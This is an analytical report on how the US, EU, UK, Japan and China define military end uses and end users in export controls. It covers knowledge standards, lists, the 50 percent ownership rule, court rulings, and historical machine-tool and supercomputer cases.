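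METI's *補完的輸出規制の見直しについて* (2025), an outline of Japan's export control reform, sets out a use test and a user test. The use test is met if the item will serve the development, production or use of goods in the weapons category of Japan's control list. The user test is met if the recipient does such work, plans to do it or has done it in the past. For countries under a UN arms embargo, the tests apply to nearly everything except food and timber. For most others, they apply only to specified goods, including machine tools, integrated circuits, radar, drones and some measuring instruments. The law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2025) places China in this larger group.

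The ministry identifies the specified goods by customs code. A shipping clerk can check a code quickly, but the method leaves gaps. The list includes codes for processors and memory chips but not for complete computers. A Japanese company selling the workstation to the Chinese laboratory would therefore not have to apply the tests, although it would if it sold the processor separately. METI (2025) confirms in answers to exporters that parts and accessories count only if their own codes are listed. The ministry can still require a licence for other goods by notice.

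The user test also has an exception, absent from the American clause, for items whose purpose and terms of sale make it clear that they are not for weapons. A Japanese exporter could supply a machine tool without a licence to a factory that builds both airliners and fighters if it could show that the tool would go to the airliner line.

Exporters decide what is "clear" by working through about twenty questions, which METI revised with American red flags in mind. The questions include whether the buyer wants an abnormal quantity of spare parts and whether it shows no interest in having the machine installed. The bakery example from the American guidance also appears, but here the bakery orders several high-performance lasers.

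Japan interprets knowledge of the user narrowly. According to METI (2025), a press report that a customer makes weapons does not meet the user test. The information must be in the contract, in documents the exporter has obtained or in a message from the buyer's side. The ministry also publishes a list of foreign users that exporters must check. METI's *大量破壊兵器等の懸念又は通常兵器の開発等、取引状況等の確認を要する外国・地域所在団体の情報を提供する「外国ユーザーリスト」を改正しました* (2025) puts the list at 835 organisations in 15 countries and regions, and stresses that it is not a list of banned customers.

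Export controls are looser for friendly armed forces. Japanese exporters with suitable internal controls, for example, can use a general licence to supply the armed forces, police and intelligence bodies of seven Asian countries. Vietnam is one of the seven, but in 2024 BIS proposed to include it among the countries covered by its intelligence controls. Close allies such as Japan and the United States can therefore disagree about whether supplying a particular intelligence service is a problem, even if they define intelligence services the same way.

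### China's law and its bans on military users

China's Export Control Law, which took effect in December 2020, defines dual-use items as goods, technologies and services that have both civilian and military uses or that help to increase military potential. Under the catch-all in Article 12, exporters need a licence for unlisted items if they know, should know or have been told by the authorities that the items may be used for weapons of mass destruction or terrorism, or may endanger China's "national security and interests". Ordinary military use is not a separate ground, but the authorities have little need for one because "national security and interests" can cover most foreign military purchases they oppose.

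Detailed regulations on dual-use items followed on 1 December 2024. They require applicants to identify the end user and end use, and they give the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) two lists of named parties. MOFCOM can bar organisations on the control list from receiving dual-use items. The watch list is for buyers whose identity or use of the goods the ministry could not verify. Neither the law nor the regulations define a military user or a military use.

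Two days later the ministry used both terms in a ban aimed at the United States. Guangxi News' *商务部：《关于加强相关两用物项对美国出口管制的公告》部分暂停实施* (2026) reprints Announcement 46 of 2024. Its first clause prohibits exports of dual-use items to American military users or for military uses. Under the second, the ministry will in principle refuse exports to the United States of items related to gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, and will examine the users and uses of graphite more strictly. The ministry also threatens legal action against anyone, in any country, who passes Chinese-origin items to Americans in breach of these rules.

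The first clause applies to all dual-use items, according to a table by the law firm Pillsbury. This presumably means the items on China's control list, which already needed a licence. Unlike a catch-all, the clause therefore brings no new products under control, but it rules out approval for one class of buyer. Under the American clause, officials can still approve a sale.

China imposed a similar ban on Japan on 6 January 2026, in Announcement 1 of 2026. It prohibits dual-use exports to Japanese military users, for military uses, and to any other user or for any other use that would help raise Japan's military strength. The last category could cover a shipyard or a maker of specialised steel that has no military contracts.

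In February the ministry put 20 Japanese organisations on the control list, according to *预警信息快报* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese trade-promotion body CCPIT. It put another 20, including the carmaker Subaru, on the watch list because it could not verify end users and end uses, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

### AI research "with potential military uses"

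Only one of these Chinese export rules mentions AI, and it is about rare earths. On 9 October 2025 the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) issued *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), known as Announcement 61. It required foreign companies to get Chinese permission before exporting certain magnets, metals and other materials of Chinese origin to third countries. It was also to cover foreign-made products in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of the value. Each seller had to give the next buyer a declaration explaining the rule, so that the obligation would pass down the supply chain with the material.

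Under the notice, the ministry would in principle refuse applications for foreign military users, for organisations on its two lists and for subsidiaries at least half owned by them. It would also refuse applications for items that were for, or could be used for, weapons of mass destruction, terrorism, military use or "improving potential military capabilities". White & Case's *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls* describes the policy on military users and uses as presumptive denial, the same approach BIS takes to Chinese military buyers. Humanitarian shipments needed no permit, only an email to the ministry within ten working days.

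A separate clause provided case-by-case review for advanced chips, for the equipment and materials to make them, and for research and development of AI "with potential military uses". The notice did not control AI models or AI research as such, but it would have applied to a laboratory that bought a covered magnet or a component containing one.

The word "potential" makes the AI clause very broad. The American and European definitions depend on what a particular item is intended for, while this clause depends on what a technology could do, whatever the researcher intends. Nearly any general-purpose model could help a military planner. If that is enough, the clause covers most serious AI research, and the ministry did not indicate what else it would look for if it is not.

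The AI clause also overlaps with the stricter one. An AI project that might improve a country's military capabilities fits both the category the ministry would refuse and the one it would consider case by case. The AI clause presumably prevails, because otherwise it would apply to almost nothing. If so, the ministry was more lenient towards AI research with potential military uses than towards other projects of possible military value. It may have done this to keep leverage in negotiations, or because refusing outright would have affected too many civilian buyers.

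### What is in force in December 2026

Only Announcement 61's rule on exports of Chinese-made materials from other countries took effect at once. The part on foreign-made products was due to start on 1 December 2025. On 7 November 2025, MOFCOM's *商务部、海关总署公告2025年第70号* (2025) suspended the whole notice until 10 November 2026, along with five others issued the same day in October. The AI wording had applied for about four weeks. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the ministry has since extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. The notice has not lapsed, so the AI clause will return with the rest after that date unless the ministry acts again.

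The ban on exports to American military users, in the first clause of Announcement 46, remains in place, according to Global Times. MOFCOM's *商务部公告2025年第72号* (2025) suspended only the second clause, on gallium and the other materials, in November 2025. The official text in Xinhua's *商务部：《关于加强相关两用物项对美国出口管制的公告》第二款暂停实施* (2026) continues that suspension from 28 November 2026 to 27 January 2027. The ban on Japan was in force on 13 September, according to *中国のレアアース輸出規制はいま何が有効か* (2026) by Asiatopro, a trade publication.

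The ministry has also suspended, for two months from 10 November 2026, a ban on exports to 16 American organisations it put on the control list in April 2025. Exporters may apply for licences during the suspension, according to the ministry's explanation in ifeng's *商务部：暂停实施2025年第21号公告的相关措施2个月* (2026). The first clause of Announcement 46 would presumably still bar exports to any of the 16 that is a military user.

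In two rounds of trade talks, China temporarily lifted restrictions on materials and named companies but kept its ban on exports to military users. China may give up little by keeping the ban, since the Pentagon is unlikely to buy much directly from China. Beijing may also regard the ban, unlike the other restrictions, as a matter of security rather than bargaining.

### A shared vocabulary with different meanings

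Chinese drafters have clearly studied American rules. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, finds the chip thresholds and AI description in Announcement 61 almost identical to the core of BIS's controls on China. Mayer Brown (2025) says the 50 percent ownership rule likewise mirrors the one BIS had adopted shortly before. Both governments sort licence applications by end user and end use, refuse military buyers by default and publish lists of suspect organisations.

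These definitions are hard to apply to particular buyers. Boeing makes both airliners and fighter jets, so if China used the American test, Boeing would be a military user even when it bought magnets for an airliner. MOFCOM has not said whether it takes that view, or whether "military user" includes the US Coast Guard, a police department or a university with a Pentagon contract. BIS has answered such questions about Chinese buyers, though Beijing might not accept its answer about Chinese police.

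Definitions of "military use" differ even more. Unlike the American term, the Chinese term is not tied to published lists of military goods. China's measures on rare earths and Japan also add phrases about military potential or strength that could cover much of an industrial economy.

This vagueness is useful to a ministry that controls its own country's exports, because it can decide each case as it likes. In an agreement between the United States and China, it would cause problems for both. Each could promise not to put an AI system to "military use", mean something different by it, and sincerely accuse the other of cheating. They would do better to agree on a list of activities or organizations than to rely on the shared term.

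| Text | Uses covered | Users covered | Countries | Knowledge required | Power to notify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, section 744.21 | Incorporation into listed military goods, or support for them | Armed services, national police, intelligence bodies, firms supporting military end uses | China and four others for specified items; Russia and Belarus for all items | Knowledge, including awareness of a high probability | Yes |
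| EU, Article 4 | Three limbs tied to military lists | None | Countries under an arms embargo | Awareness, which the exporter must report | Yes |
| Wassenaar statement, 2003 | Each state's own definition | None | Countries under an arms embargo | Awareness, which the exporter must report | Yes |
| UK, as widened in 2022 | Close to the EU's | Military, paramilitary, police, security and intelligence bodies, and those acting for them | 17 destinations, including China | Awareness for uses; a notice for users | Yes, and the user rule depends on it |
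| Japan, since October 2025 | Development, production or use of weapons | Those that do such work, plan to or have done it | Most countries for specified goods; UN-embargoed countries for nearly all | Contract, documents, a message from the buyer's side, or the user list | Yes, now also for 27 trusted countries |
| China, Export Control Law, Article 12 | Weapons of mass destruction, terrorism, danger to national security and interests | None specified | All | Knows or should know | Yes |
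| China, Announcement 46, first clause (in force) | "Military use", undefined | "Military users", undefined | United States | None stated | None stated |
| China, Announcement 1 of 2026 (in force in September 2026) | Military use, or anything that raises military strength | Military users, and others who raise military strength | Japan | None stated | None stated |
| China, Announcement 61 (suspended to 10 January 2027) | Military use or potential; AI research with potential military uses case by case | Foreign military users, listed bodies and their half-owned subsidiaries | All outside China | None stated | None stated |

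## How much must a seller know, and who settles doubtful cases?

In the workstation example, the American company knew about the laboratory's drone contract. A real seller may have only a purchase order, a delivery address and the customer's website. Unless BIS has named the customer or sent the exporter a notice, section 744.21 requires a licence only when the exporter has "knowledge" of a military end use or user. However well the rule defined "military", it would achieve little if sellers could safely avoid finding out who their customers were.

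### What counts as knowledge

Under the EAR, knowledge includes "an awareness of a high probability" as well as certainty (Morgan Lewis, 2025). BIS can infer that awareness when a company consciously disregards known facts or deliberately avoids learning more. For example, an exporter that suspects a customer of repairing missiles cannot claim ignorance by refusing to open the customer's brochure.

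BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance turns this into a procedure. A company should look for red flags in the information that reaches it in the normal course of business. If there are none, it can generally accept the customer's account of the purchase. Otherwise it has to ask questions, weigh the answers with everything else it knows, and then resolve the concern, apply for a licence or drop the sale. BIS also warns companies not to blind themselves, for example by telling sales staff to stop customers from mentioning what a product is for. What one employee knows can count as the company's knowledge.

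Buyers can learn which answers lead suppliers to refuse a sale. *United States v. Zhen Zhou Wu*, a 2013 decision of the federal appeals court in Boston (the First Circuit), describes how Chitron, a broker that bought American electronic parts for customers in China, dealt with its suppliers. In 2001 and 2002 suppliers began asking where the parts would go and whether they would be used in products with military applications. Zhen Zhou Wu, who ran the company, told an employee that the key was to avoid giving end-user information and get the parts ordered. Years earlier, the manager of the American office had lost a sale by mentioning a Chinese customer, and had called it a "big lesson" in telling suppliers less. By 2005 suppliers were telling the office every day that it needed export licences. Many of them had asked the right question and refused to sell, but Chitron went on exporting.

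### The price of asking

A seller that asks more questions takes on more risk, because it may learn something that triggers the licence requirement, and BIS will probably refuse a licence to sell to a Chinese military buyer. A rival that saw no red flag and asked nothing can lawfully make the same sale.

An inquiry can add to a company's liability by giving it knowledge of a violation, as happened to Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip-design software. According to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), Cadence sold to a customer that was an alias of China's National University of Defense Technology, which is on the Entity List. Cadence's lawyers found red flags linking the two and worked to end the relationship. The company then exported to another organisation associated with the customer and the university, and BIS charged those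 exports under General Prohibition 10, which forbids going ahead with a transaction while knowing of a violation.

The usual reply is that ignoring red flags itself counts as knowledge, so a company gains nothing by not asking. The Cadence case also supports this. Ignorance would not have protected the company, because BIS alleged that it had "reason to know" who its customer was and was aware of circumstances that should have prompted more diligence.

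This reply is right that a company gains nothing by ignoring a warning, but a company can still benefit from never receiving one. An exporter with sparse customer records and no staff who read Chinese will come across fewer red flags than a careful competitor, and the guidance does not generally require it to look for them. Companies can benefit even more under Japan's narrower test, because a press report that a customer makes weapons does not count.

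A government can weaken this incentive by holding sellers liable regardless of what they knew. Morgan Lewis explains that BIS's restrictions on parties on the Entity List and the Military End-User List work this way. A company that ships to a listed party without a required licence has broken the rule even if it did not recognise the name, although what it knew affects the penalty.

The same approach can cover companies that merely help with an export. BIS accused FedEx of 53 violations for carrying aircraft parts and equipment to listed organisations in France and Pakistan. According to BIS, FedEx's screening software flagged a recipient only if its name exactly matched the full name on the Entity List, even when the address was identical. FedEx settled, then sued, arguing in *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce* (D.C. Circuit, 2022) that BIS could not hold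 it liable for "aiding and abetting" without proof that it knew of the wrongdoing.

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, rejected FedEx's argument that civil liability for aiding and abetting an export violation requires knowledge, because Congress had required wilfulness for criminal penalties but not for civil ones. Commerce had also removed the word "knowingly" from its regulation in the 1980s, and Congress later kept the regulation in force. Two years after that ruling, the same court read similar words differently in laws on importing plant and animal products. It set aside a $1 million fine against Amazon because liability for aiding and abetting generally requires conscious participation (D.C. Circuit, 2024). A drafter who wants liability without knowledge would be wise to say so explicitly.

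Strict liability works well when a rule lists prohibited parties by name, because a carrier that handles 15 million packages a day can check addresses against a list, but could not investigate whether each recipient maintains military aircraft.

### Letters, lists and published answers

Sellers cannot investigate everything, so BIS can decide some cases for them. Its most direct method is the is-informed letter, which tells a company that specified exports now need a licence. BIS's *§ 744.21 Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'* allows such a letter when there is an "unacceptable risk" of military use or diversion, so BIS does not have to establish that the use will be military. The letter can cover any item, while the exporter's own duty for China covers only the items listed in the supplement.

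The procedure is quick because the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration can give or authorise the notice orally, as long as written confirmation follows within two working days. The recipient then knows exactly which sales need a licence, but its competitors may not know about the notice.

A published list gives everyone the same notice. BIS created the Military End-User List after members of the public asked it to identify military end users by name and address, according to Wiley's *Commerce Creates Military End User List*. The licence requirement applies whether the listed organisation is the purchaser, an intermediary, the recipient or the end user. Sellers therefore do not have to work out which party will use the goods, which is often the hardest part of applying the definition.

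Companies can also ask for an advisory opinion before they ship. An opinion helps the company that asks, but it takes time and may not help anyone else. The State Department, for example, does not formally publish its decisions in the comparable procedure for deciding whether a product is on the US Munitions List.

Anyone can read BIS's published answers to frequently asked questions, but they settle fewer cases. When BIS widened the military clause in April 2020, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2020) warned that the words "entirely or in part", combined with complicated Chinese ownership structures, would make due diligence very difficult. According to Baker McKenzie, BIS published 32 answers on 26 June, three days before the rule took effect.

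The answers resolved several common cases, including a computer supplier with some military customers, an airliner-parts maker that does a little work on fighter jets, and a subsidiary of a military contractor. An exporter can apply the answers without deciding how important a firm's military business is, because they depend on what the firm itself does.

Cases between these examples remain uncertain. Suppose a Chinese software company sells a standard scheduling program to airlines and adapts a version for an air force. Maintaining the air force's jets would make the company a military end user, but selling the standard program to military customers would not. If the adapted version schedules repairs to fighters, it may directly facilitate maintenance, but if it assigns pilots to missions, the definition may not cover it. BIS avoided much the same question in its answer about laptops used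 to command troops.

The answers also left exporters to do the investigating. WilmerHale wrote that the answers effectively deputised companies to identify high-risk users. A company could learn from the answers what to look for, but not how much searching would be enough if it found nothing.

### The 50 percent rule

BIS had long treated subsidiaries as legally distinct, so a listing generally covered only the organisation named. To close this gap, the Affiliates Rule of 30 September 2025 extended the restrictions to foreign companies at least half owned, directly or indirectly, by listed parties. These were parties on the Entity List, the Military End-User List and part of the Treasury's sanctions list. Miller & Chevalier notes that the Treasury already used the same ownership test for its own sanctions.

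The test adds together the stakes that listed companies hold in a firm, so if one owns 30 percent and another owns 25 percent, the restrictions apply to the firm. If its owners are subject to different restrictions, the strictest apply. If listed companies hold only 49 percent, the firm is outside the rule, though BIS would treat such a large minority stake as a red flag. The firm's own work does not matter, so exports to a hotel owned by a listed aircraft group would need the same licences as exports to the group.

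The rule also addressed the incentive not to ask, which arises because ignorance can make a sale easier under the ordinary guidance. According to Miller & Chevalier, an exporter that knew or had reason to know that a listed party might own part of a customer had an "affirmative duty" to find out how much. Overlapping board members could be enough to trigger this duty. Freshfields, another law firm, describes a new entry in the guidance, Red Flag 29, that covered this situation. WilmerHale's *Beware of Affiliates* (2025) pointed out that a company that could not determine the ownership might have to abandon the sale.

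But a precise threshold is useful only if the seller can find the facts. Exporters no longer had to judge whether a subsidiary was military, but they had to trace shareholdings through private companies in countries where ownership records may be poor or closed to foreigners. A buyer trying to avoid the rule could also keep its listed owners' stake just below half.

The Affiliates Rule was in effect for less than two months. *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (Egan, Fisch and colleagues, 2025) reports that BIS suspended it on 10 November 2025 as part of a trade deal with China. BIS went back to treating subsidiaries as legally distinct, but Blank Rome notes that the agency still expected exporters to check an unlisted subsidiary of a listed company for red flags.

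The suspension also caused confusion. ArentFox Schiff compared the notice with the original rule and found that BIS had suspended the change to the Entity List but apparently not the matching change to the Military End-User List. A company reading the text literally could have concluded that half-owned subsidiaries of Chinese military end users were still covered.

Under the original terms, the rule would have returned automatically in November 2026. On 9 November, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension until 10 January 2027. The notice describes the amendments to all five affected parts of the regulations as suspended, which suggests that BIS considers the whole rule suspended. In December 2026, majority ownership by a listed company therefore does not by itself trigger a licence requirement, but the rule will return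 in January unless BIS acts again.

DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) connects the extension to the truce between the two countries. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that China's extension of its own suspension, announced the same day, came out of the eighth round of trade talks. In its notice, BIS gives no security reason for the delay and says it has yet to consider the public comments on the rule. An American company's duties towards a Chinese subsidiary changed in November 2025 even though the subsidiary's military work did not. Governments can use notices to give sellers clear answers, but they can also give up those answers in trade negotiations.

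### How courts have read similar wording

American courts have mostly rejected exporters' arguments that the wording of these laws is too vague to support a conviction. In the First Circuit's *United States v. Lachman* (2004), the disputed phrase was "specially designed". The case concerned hot isostatic presses, which squeeze material evenly from all sides and can make carbon dense enough for missile parts. Exporters needed a licence for a press with a chamber at least five inches wide, and for controls "specially designed" for such a press.

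The defendants had agreed in 1985 to supply India with an 18-inch press. In 1987 they changed the order to a 4.9-inch press, just below the threshold. On the same day, the president of one of the companies signed a letter saying that the accompanying equipment, including the control panel, would have spare capacity for a larger press. The panel they shipped could control five heating zones, although the small press had only two. Three years later their engineers connected it to a larger press from Switzerland.

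The defendants argued that "specially designed" meant designed exclusively for a controlled press. The minutes of a 1975 meeting of Western governments on export controls supported this reading, since the US delegation had explained the term as meaning equipment used solely for a particular purpose. Former Commerce officials also swore that they had understood it this way, and one had said so at industry seminars. The trial judge found the term unconstitutionally vague and overturned the jury's guilty verdicts.

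The appeals court reinstated the convictions but left the trial judge to decide whether to order a new trial. It found that dictionaries supported both readings and chose the broader one because of the law's purpose. If the law covered only items designed exclusively for controlled products, a manufacturer could escape control by adding a harmless function. The court therefore held that an item is specially designed for a controlled product if someone intentionally created it for use with that product and it can be used that way in fact, not just in theory.

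On vagueness, the court reasoned that the rule applied to sophisticated businesses that could consult lawyers and ask Commerce for an advisory opinion. It gave no weight to officials' private views or to remarks at seminars. The unclear definition thus survived partly because businesses could ask for an official answer, even though officials themselves had disagreed about its meaning.

The same court took a similar view of vagueness in Wu's case. Two of the charges concerned tiny chips called phase shifters. The government said they were on the Munitions List because they were specifically designed for military electronics and not in normal commercial use. The judges conceded that an ordinary person might not recognise such a chip as military. But Wu had presented himself as an expert on export compliance, suppliers had warned Chitron that the chips were controlled, and the law punished only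 wilful violations.

The appeals court nevertheless threw out the convictions on those two charges. The Commerce Department had classified the chips as dual-use in 2002. In 2003 a Defense Department committee told the manufacturer that they belonged under the State Department's stricter rules, but nobody made this public. Chitron exported the chips in 2006, and the State Department did not rule on one of the two models until December 2007. The trial judge had told the jury to accept the State Department's view. The appeals court held that the government could not decide after an export that it had been illegal and take that question away from the jury. A designation made before the export could have bound the jury.

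Defendants have continued to challenge export control rules as unconstitutionally vague. Export Compliance Daily's *Defendants in Criminal Case Argue ITAR Specially Designed Provision Unconstitutionally Vague* (2024) reports that Quadrant, a company prosecuted over magnets, called the government's search for equivalent commercial products a "guessing game". It acknowledged that many earlier challenges had failed.

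None of these cases interpreted "military end use". *Lachman* suggests that a court deciding how directly an item must "support" a weapon would start from the law's purpose and might well choose a broad reading. But the *Lachman* court also recognised that an agency's contradictory public statements can deprive a company of fair notice. An exporter that relied on BIS's published interpretation, "direct facilitation", would therefore have a better defence than one that relied on remarks at a seminar.

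### Challenging a listing

An organisation that thinks BIS has listed it wrongly has little chance in court. Changji Esquel, which runs a spinning mill in Xinjiang, China, sued after BIS put it on the Entity List in 2020 for using forced labour. It denied the accusation and argued that the law allowed BIS to list organisations for reasons such as weapons proliferation, terrorism and military programmes that pose a threat, but not for human rights abuses.

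In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022), the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the listing. Congress had excluded these decisions from the ordinary judicial review of government agencies, so the company could win only by showing that Commerce had plainly broken a clear and mandatory limit in the statute. The court compared this type of claim to a "Hail Mary pass", a long throw in American football with little chance of success. The statute also let Commerce take other necessary actions, which the judges read as broad enough to cover the listing.

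BIS's regulation requires "specific and articulable facts" for a listing, and Changji said BIS had given none. The court doubted that it could enforce the regulation in this type of case, and said it would not in any event examine the evidence or the adequacy of BIS's explanation.

A company on the Military End-User List would presumably face the same obstacles. It could tell BIS's committee that it does no military work, but a court would be unlikely to check the committee's answer against the definition. In a law review comment, Moloney (2025) criticises the secrecy and long delays of the Entity List process and proposes that the committee give listed parties a factual justification.

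### Where sellers found certainty

Wu's other convictions involved a clear rule. Chitron had also exported electronic converters that worked from minus 55 to 125 degrees Celsius, a range specified on the Commerce Control List. For the first shipment in the indictment, the court could confirm that the rule applied by checking the manufacturer's data sheet against the list. The government had to classify the phase shifters, by contrast, according to what they were designed for, and two departments had disagreed about them for years.

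The military end-use clause gives exporters similar certainty about items, because its supplement describes them in technical terms. Most of the certainty about uses and users has come from notices. The definition settles obvious cases, such as a missile factory or an air force, and BIS's answers settle some others. In other cases, a seller can be confident that it needs a licence mainly when BIS has named the customer or sent a letter. If a customer is not on the list, the seller cannot be equally confident that it doesn't need a licence.

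The definition is still useful because BIS cannot name customers it has not discovered. It gives sellers a reason to look for military buyers that the government has not yet found, and a basis for asking BIS about doubtful ones. But a seller that wants certainty about a customer like the university laboratory has to wait for an official answer, and BIS does not have to prove to a court that the answer is correct.

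## How did use-based rules work for machine tools and computers before 2020?

An official answer is useful only if the officials know what the buyer will do with the goods. In the 1980s and 1990s, the British and American governments approved exports of machine tools for stated civilian purposes that proved false or doubtful, and the United States let computer makers decide whether a foreign customer was military. Three cases left an unusually full record because they led to a criminal trial, a congressional audit and guilty pleas. Sometimes the rule's wording did not fit the sale, but more often it did, and the people applying the rule lacked the facts or did not act on them.

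### Matrix Churchill's machine tools for Iraq

An Iraqi-controlled company bought Matrix Churchill, a British machine tool maker, in 1987. HM Customs & Excise's *The Prosecution of Henderson, Abraham and Allen (Matrix Churchill)* (1996) describes two contracts to supply Iraq. The tools in one contract, which came through the Chilean firm Industrias Cardoen, were to make fuses for shells, and those in the other were to make parts for rocket launchers. The licence applications stated a civilian use, and the government approved them.

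In 1990 West German authorities passed on intelligence that Iraq was getting the company's tools for military use, and in February 1991 Customs charged three of the company's executives. Alan Clark, a former trade minister, had met the machine tool makers' trade association in January 1988, and later said in a written statement that his remarks there concerned tools for general engineering. Under cross-examination at the executives' trial in November 1992, he in effect accepted that the manufacturers might well have concluded instead that they need not state the true use, and that a "clerk" would reject any application that mentioned a military one. The prosecution abandoned the case less than a month into the trial, and the judge directed the jury to acquit. Oxford University Press' *The Scott Report* describes a stronger admission, that Clark had known the tools could be used to make shells.

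The government appointed a senior judge, Sir Richard Scott, to investigate. According to MEED's *How the UK backed Saddam*, Scott found that ministers had never formally changed the guidelines restricting such sales to Iraq. But between August 1988 and July 1990, junior ministers agreed to interpret them more liberally, which let through machine tools that the guidelines had previously kept out. They did not tell Parliament or Customs, so the published guidelines gave a false idea of what was permitted. Customs then prosecuted exporters for sales that other parts of the government had been willing to allow.

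A military end-use clause like the EU's would have covered both contracts, because it lists production equipment for military goods. The prosecutors instead had to argue that the tools, tooling and computer programs were together "specially designed" for military purposes, or failing that, that the programs and some of the tooling were. This test fitted less well, since a general-purpose machine tool is not designed for making shells merely because its buyer makes them. The test was poorly worded, but that did not cause the acquittals.

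The government also failed to use information it had. One of the accused, Henderson, was an intelligence source. He had given his contact a bundle of blueprints in October 1989 and information about the rocket project the following March, but nobody connected the two. Customs investigators saw an intelligence report about the exports in 1989 but did not see its significance, and it went for routine destruction in May 1990, just before they first visited the company. According to The Independent, Clark told the inquiry that he never saw the reports linking the exports to an Iraqi missile project, although he considered the company's applications as a defence minister.

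Better intelligence might not have stopped the sales, because some ministers favoured the trade and had given exporters the impression that labelling goods as civilian would be enough. Scott recommended a comprehensive review of export licensing. Harwood (1997), in *Emergency Reform*, called Scott's report the first comprehensive legal analysis of the British system.

### McDonnell Douglas's machine tools for China

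American officials took more trouble over a similar sale in 1994. The aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas was closing a plant in Ohio that had made parts for the B-1 bomber and the Peacekeeper missile, and it sold some of the machine tools to CATIC, a state company that bought equipment for both China's armed forces and its civil aviation industry. GAO's *Export Controls* (1996) reconstructs what followed. (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office, is the auditor that works for Congress.)

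McDonnell Douglas declared that the tools would go to a new CATIC Machining Center in Beijing and make parts for 40 "Trunkliner" airliners, which the two companies had agreed to build in China. Nineteen of the tools needed individual licences. Some could cut metal along five axes at once, which makes aircraft parts strong but light.

Defense Department officials doubted this account. The machining centre did not exist yet, so nobody could inspect it. The Defense Intelligence Agency calculated that the tools could produce more than the 40 airliners required. In July 1994 the press reported that China would build only 20. In August the company assured the Pentagon that it had a firm contract for 40, although it had agreed in principle in May to amend that contract.

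The Commerce Department considered the risk low, partly because McDonnell Douglas staff would be on site for at least four years. The tools were worth about $5 million and the airliner programme about $1 billion. CATIC had written that the purchase would have "a big influence" on the programme. Several Pentagon officials told GAO that they expected the licences to be approved anyway, so their best strategy was to add conditions.

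On 13 September the US embassy in Beijing reported that CATIC had given a written assurance about the tools' use but had not decided where to build the centre. Commerce issued the licences the next day. Defense officials said they never received the embassy's cable.

The licences carried 14 conditions. CATIC had to keep the tools in one place until the centre was ready and use them only for the Trunkliner and related McDonnell Douglas work. No military user could have them. The conditions also required passwords, meters to record operating time and regular reports. When McDonnell Douglas staff checked in March 1995, they found six tools at the Nanchang Aircraft Company, which made fighters and cruise missiles as well as civilian products and had no part in the Trunkliner programme. The others were at two sites in the port of Tianjin. Nanchang had begun to install one of the six, a large press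 for shaping sheet metal, in a building put up specially for it.

McDonnell Douglas asked permission to leave the tools at Nanchang to make parts for trainer aircraft and motorcycles. Commerce refused, and CATIC moved them to a factory in Shanghai that assembled the airliners. The last pieces arrived in August 1996, about 17 months after the discovery. One of the tools was a press, and the Shanghai factory already had two like it and did not plan to use a third.

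GAO concluded that CATIC had moved the tools before anyone misused them, but criticised Commerce's response. Commerce took six weeks to suspend the licences for four machines not yet shipped to China, and its enforcement office opened an investigation only after six months, when the Pentagon formally requested one. According to *McDonnell Douglas Fined for Violating Export Control Laws*, the company eventually received a civil penalty of $2.12 million for false statements in its applications, the largest the law allowed.

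The wording of the licences is hard to fault, because it prohibited military uses and users outright. Officials approved the sale even though they had most of the relevant facts. A broader user clause, like the one BIS adopted for China in 2020, would probably have classed CATIC as a military end user, but the tools already needed licences, so the clause would mainly have made officials more willing to refuse them.

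The breach was discovered through the storage condition, which a visitor could check without deciding what was military. The conditions on use would have been much harder to check. During the review, one official pointed out that company staff might recognise a part that was not for a Trunkliner but could not tell whether it was for a weapon or another civilian product. Others noted that a meter records how long a machine has run but not what it has made.

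### A lower threshold for military buyers

The rule on high-performance computers relied more on judging the buyer. The executive branch announced it in October 1995, and it took effect in January 1996. It measured a computer's speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) and sorted countries into four tiers. Exporters needed no licence for the first tier, mainly Western Europe and Japan, and could sell almost nothing to the fourth, made up of countries the United States accused of supporting terrorism.

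The third tier, which included China, Russia, India and Israel, had two thresholds. Computers rated above 2,000 MTOPS needed a licence if the buyer was military or involved in spreading weapons of mass destruction. For civilian buyers, the threshold was 7,000. A Russian bank could therefore buy a computer rated at 5,000 without a licence, but a Russian tank factory could not.

*Export Controls* (Johnson, 1997), testimony by a GAO official, explains the gap. The government expected computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS to be sold worldwide within two years, so it saw little point in requiring licences for every buyer. It accepted that slower machines might be even harder to control, but did not want American companies to support weapons proliferation or certain foreign military programmes. The lower threshold was thus partly meant to keep those companies from helping, whether or not the buyer could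 find a computer elsewhere.

The figures had a weak basis. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found that officials could not explain or document why they had chosen 2,000, even though computers below 4,000 or 5,000 were already uncontrollable according to the Stanford University study they relied on. GAO added that the study gave no empirical evidence for this claim. A companion GAO report noted that the government had not determined how fast a computer particular countries would need for military purposes other than nuclear weapons.

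Under the rule, exporters took over work that licensing officers had done. They had to compare the computer's speed with the threshold, screen the buyer and its intended use, and keep a record of every sale above 2,000 MTOPS. Commerce published warning signs and urged companies to ask when in doubt. The number of licences it issued for these computers fell from 395 in the 1995 fiscal year to 42 in 1997.

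Many sellers did not know who their final customers were. One company sold through several resellers but reported only one of them. Another collected end-use statements from its resellers rather than from the computers' users, and for several sales it listed the end use as "resale". A third showed that better records were possible by requiring its resellers to obtain statements from the final buyers.

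In China the definition of a military buyer was also a problem, because some institutions did both civilian and military work. In 1996 Silicon Graphics, a Californian computer maker, sold the Chinese Academy of Sciences a powerful machine without a licence. The Wisconsin Project's *Chinese Missile Site Gets U.S. Supercomputer* criticised the sale on the grounds that the academy helped to develop long-range missiles. Silicon Graphics might have discovered the missile work with more research, but it would still have had to decide how much of that work made a scientific academy a military buyer.

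### Computers for Russian weapons laboratories

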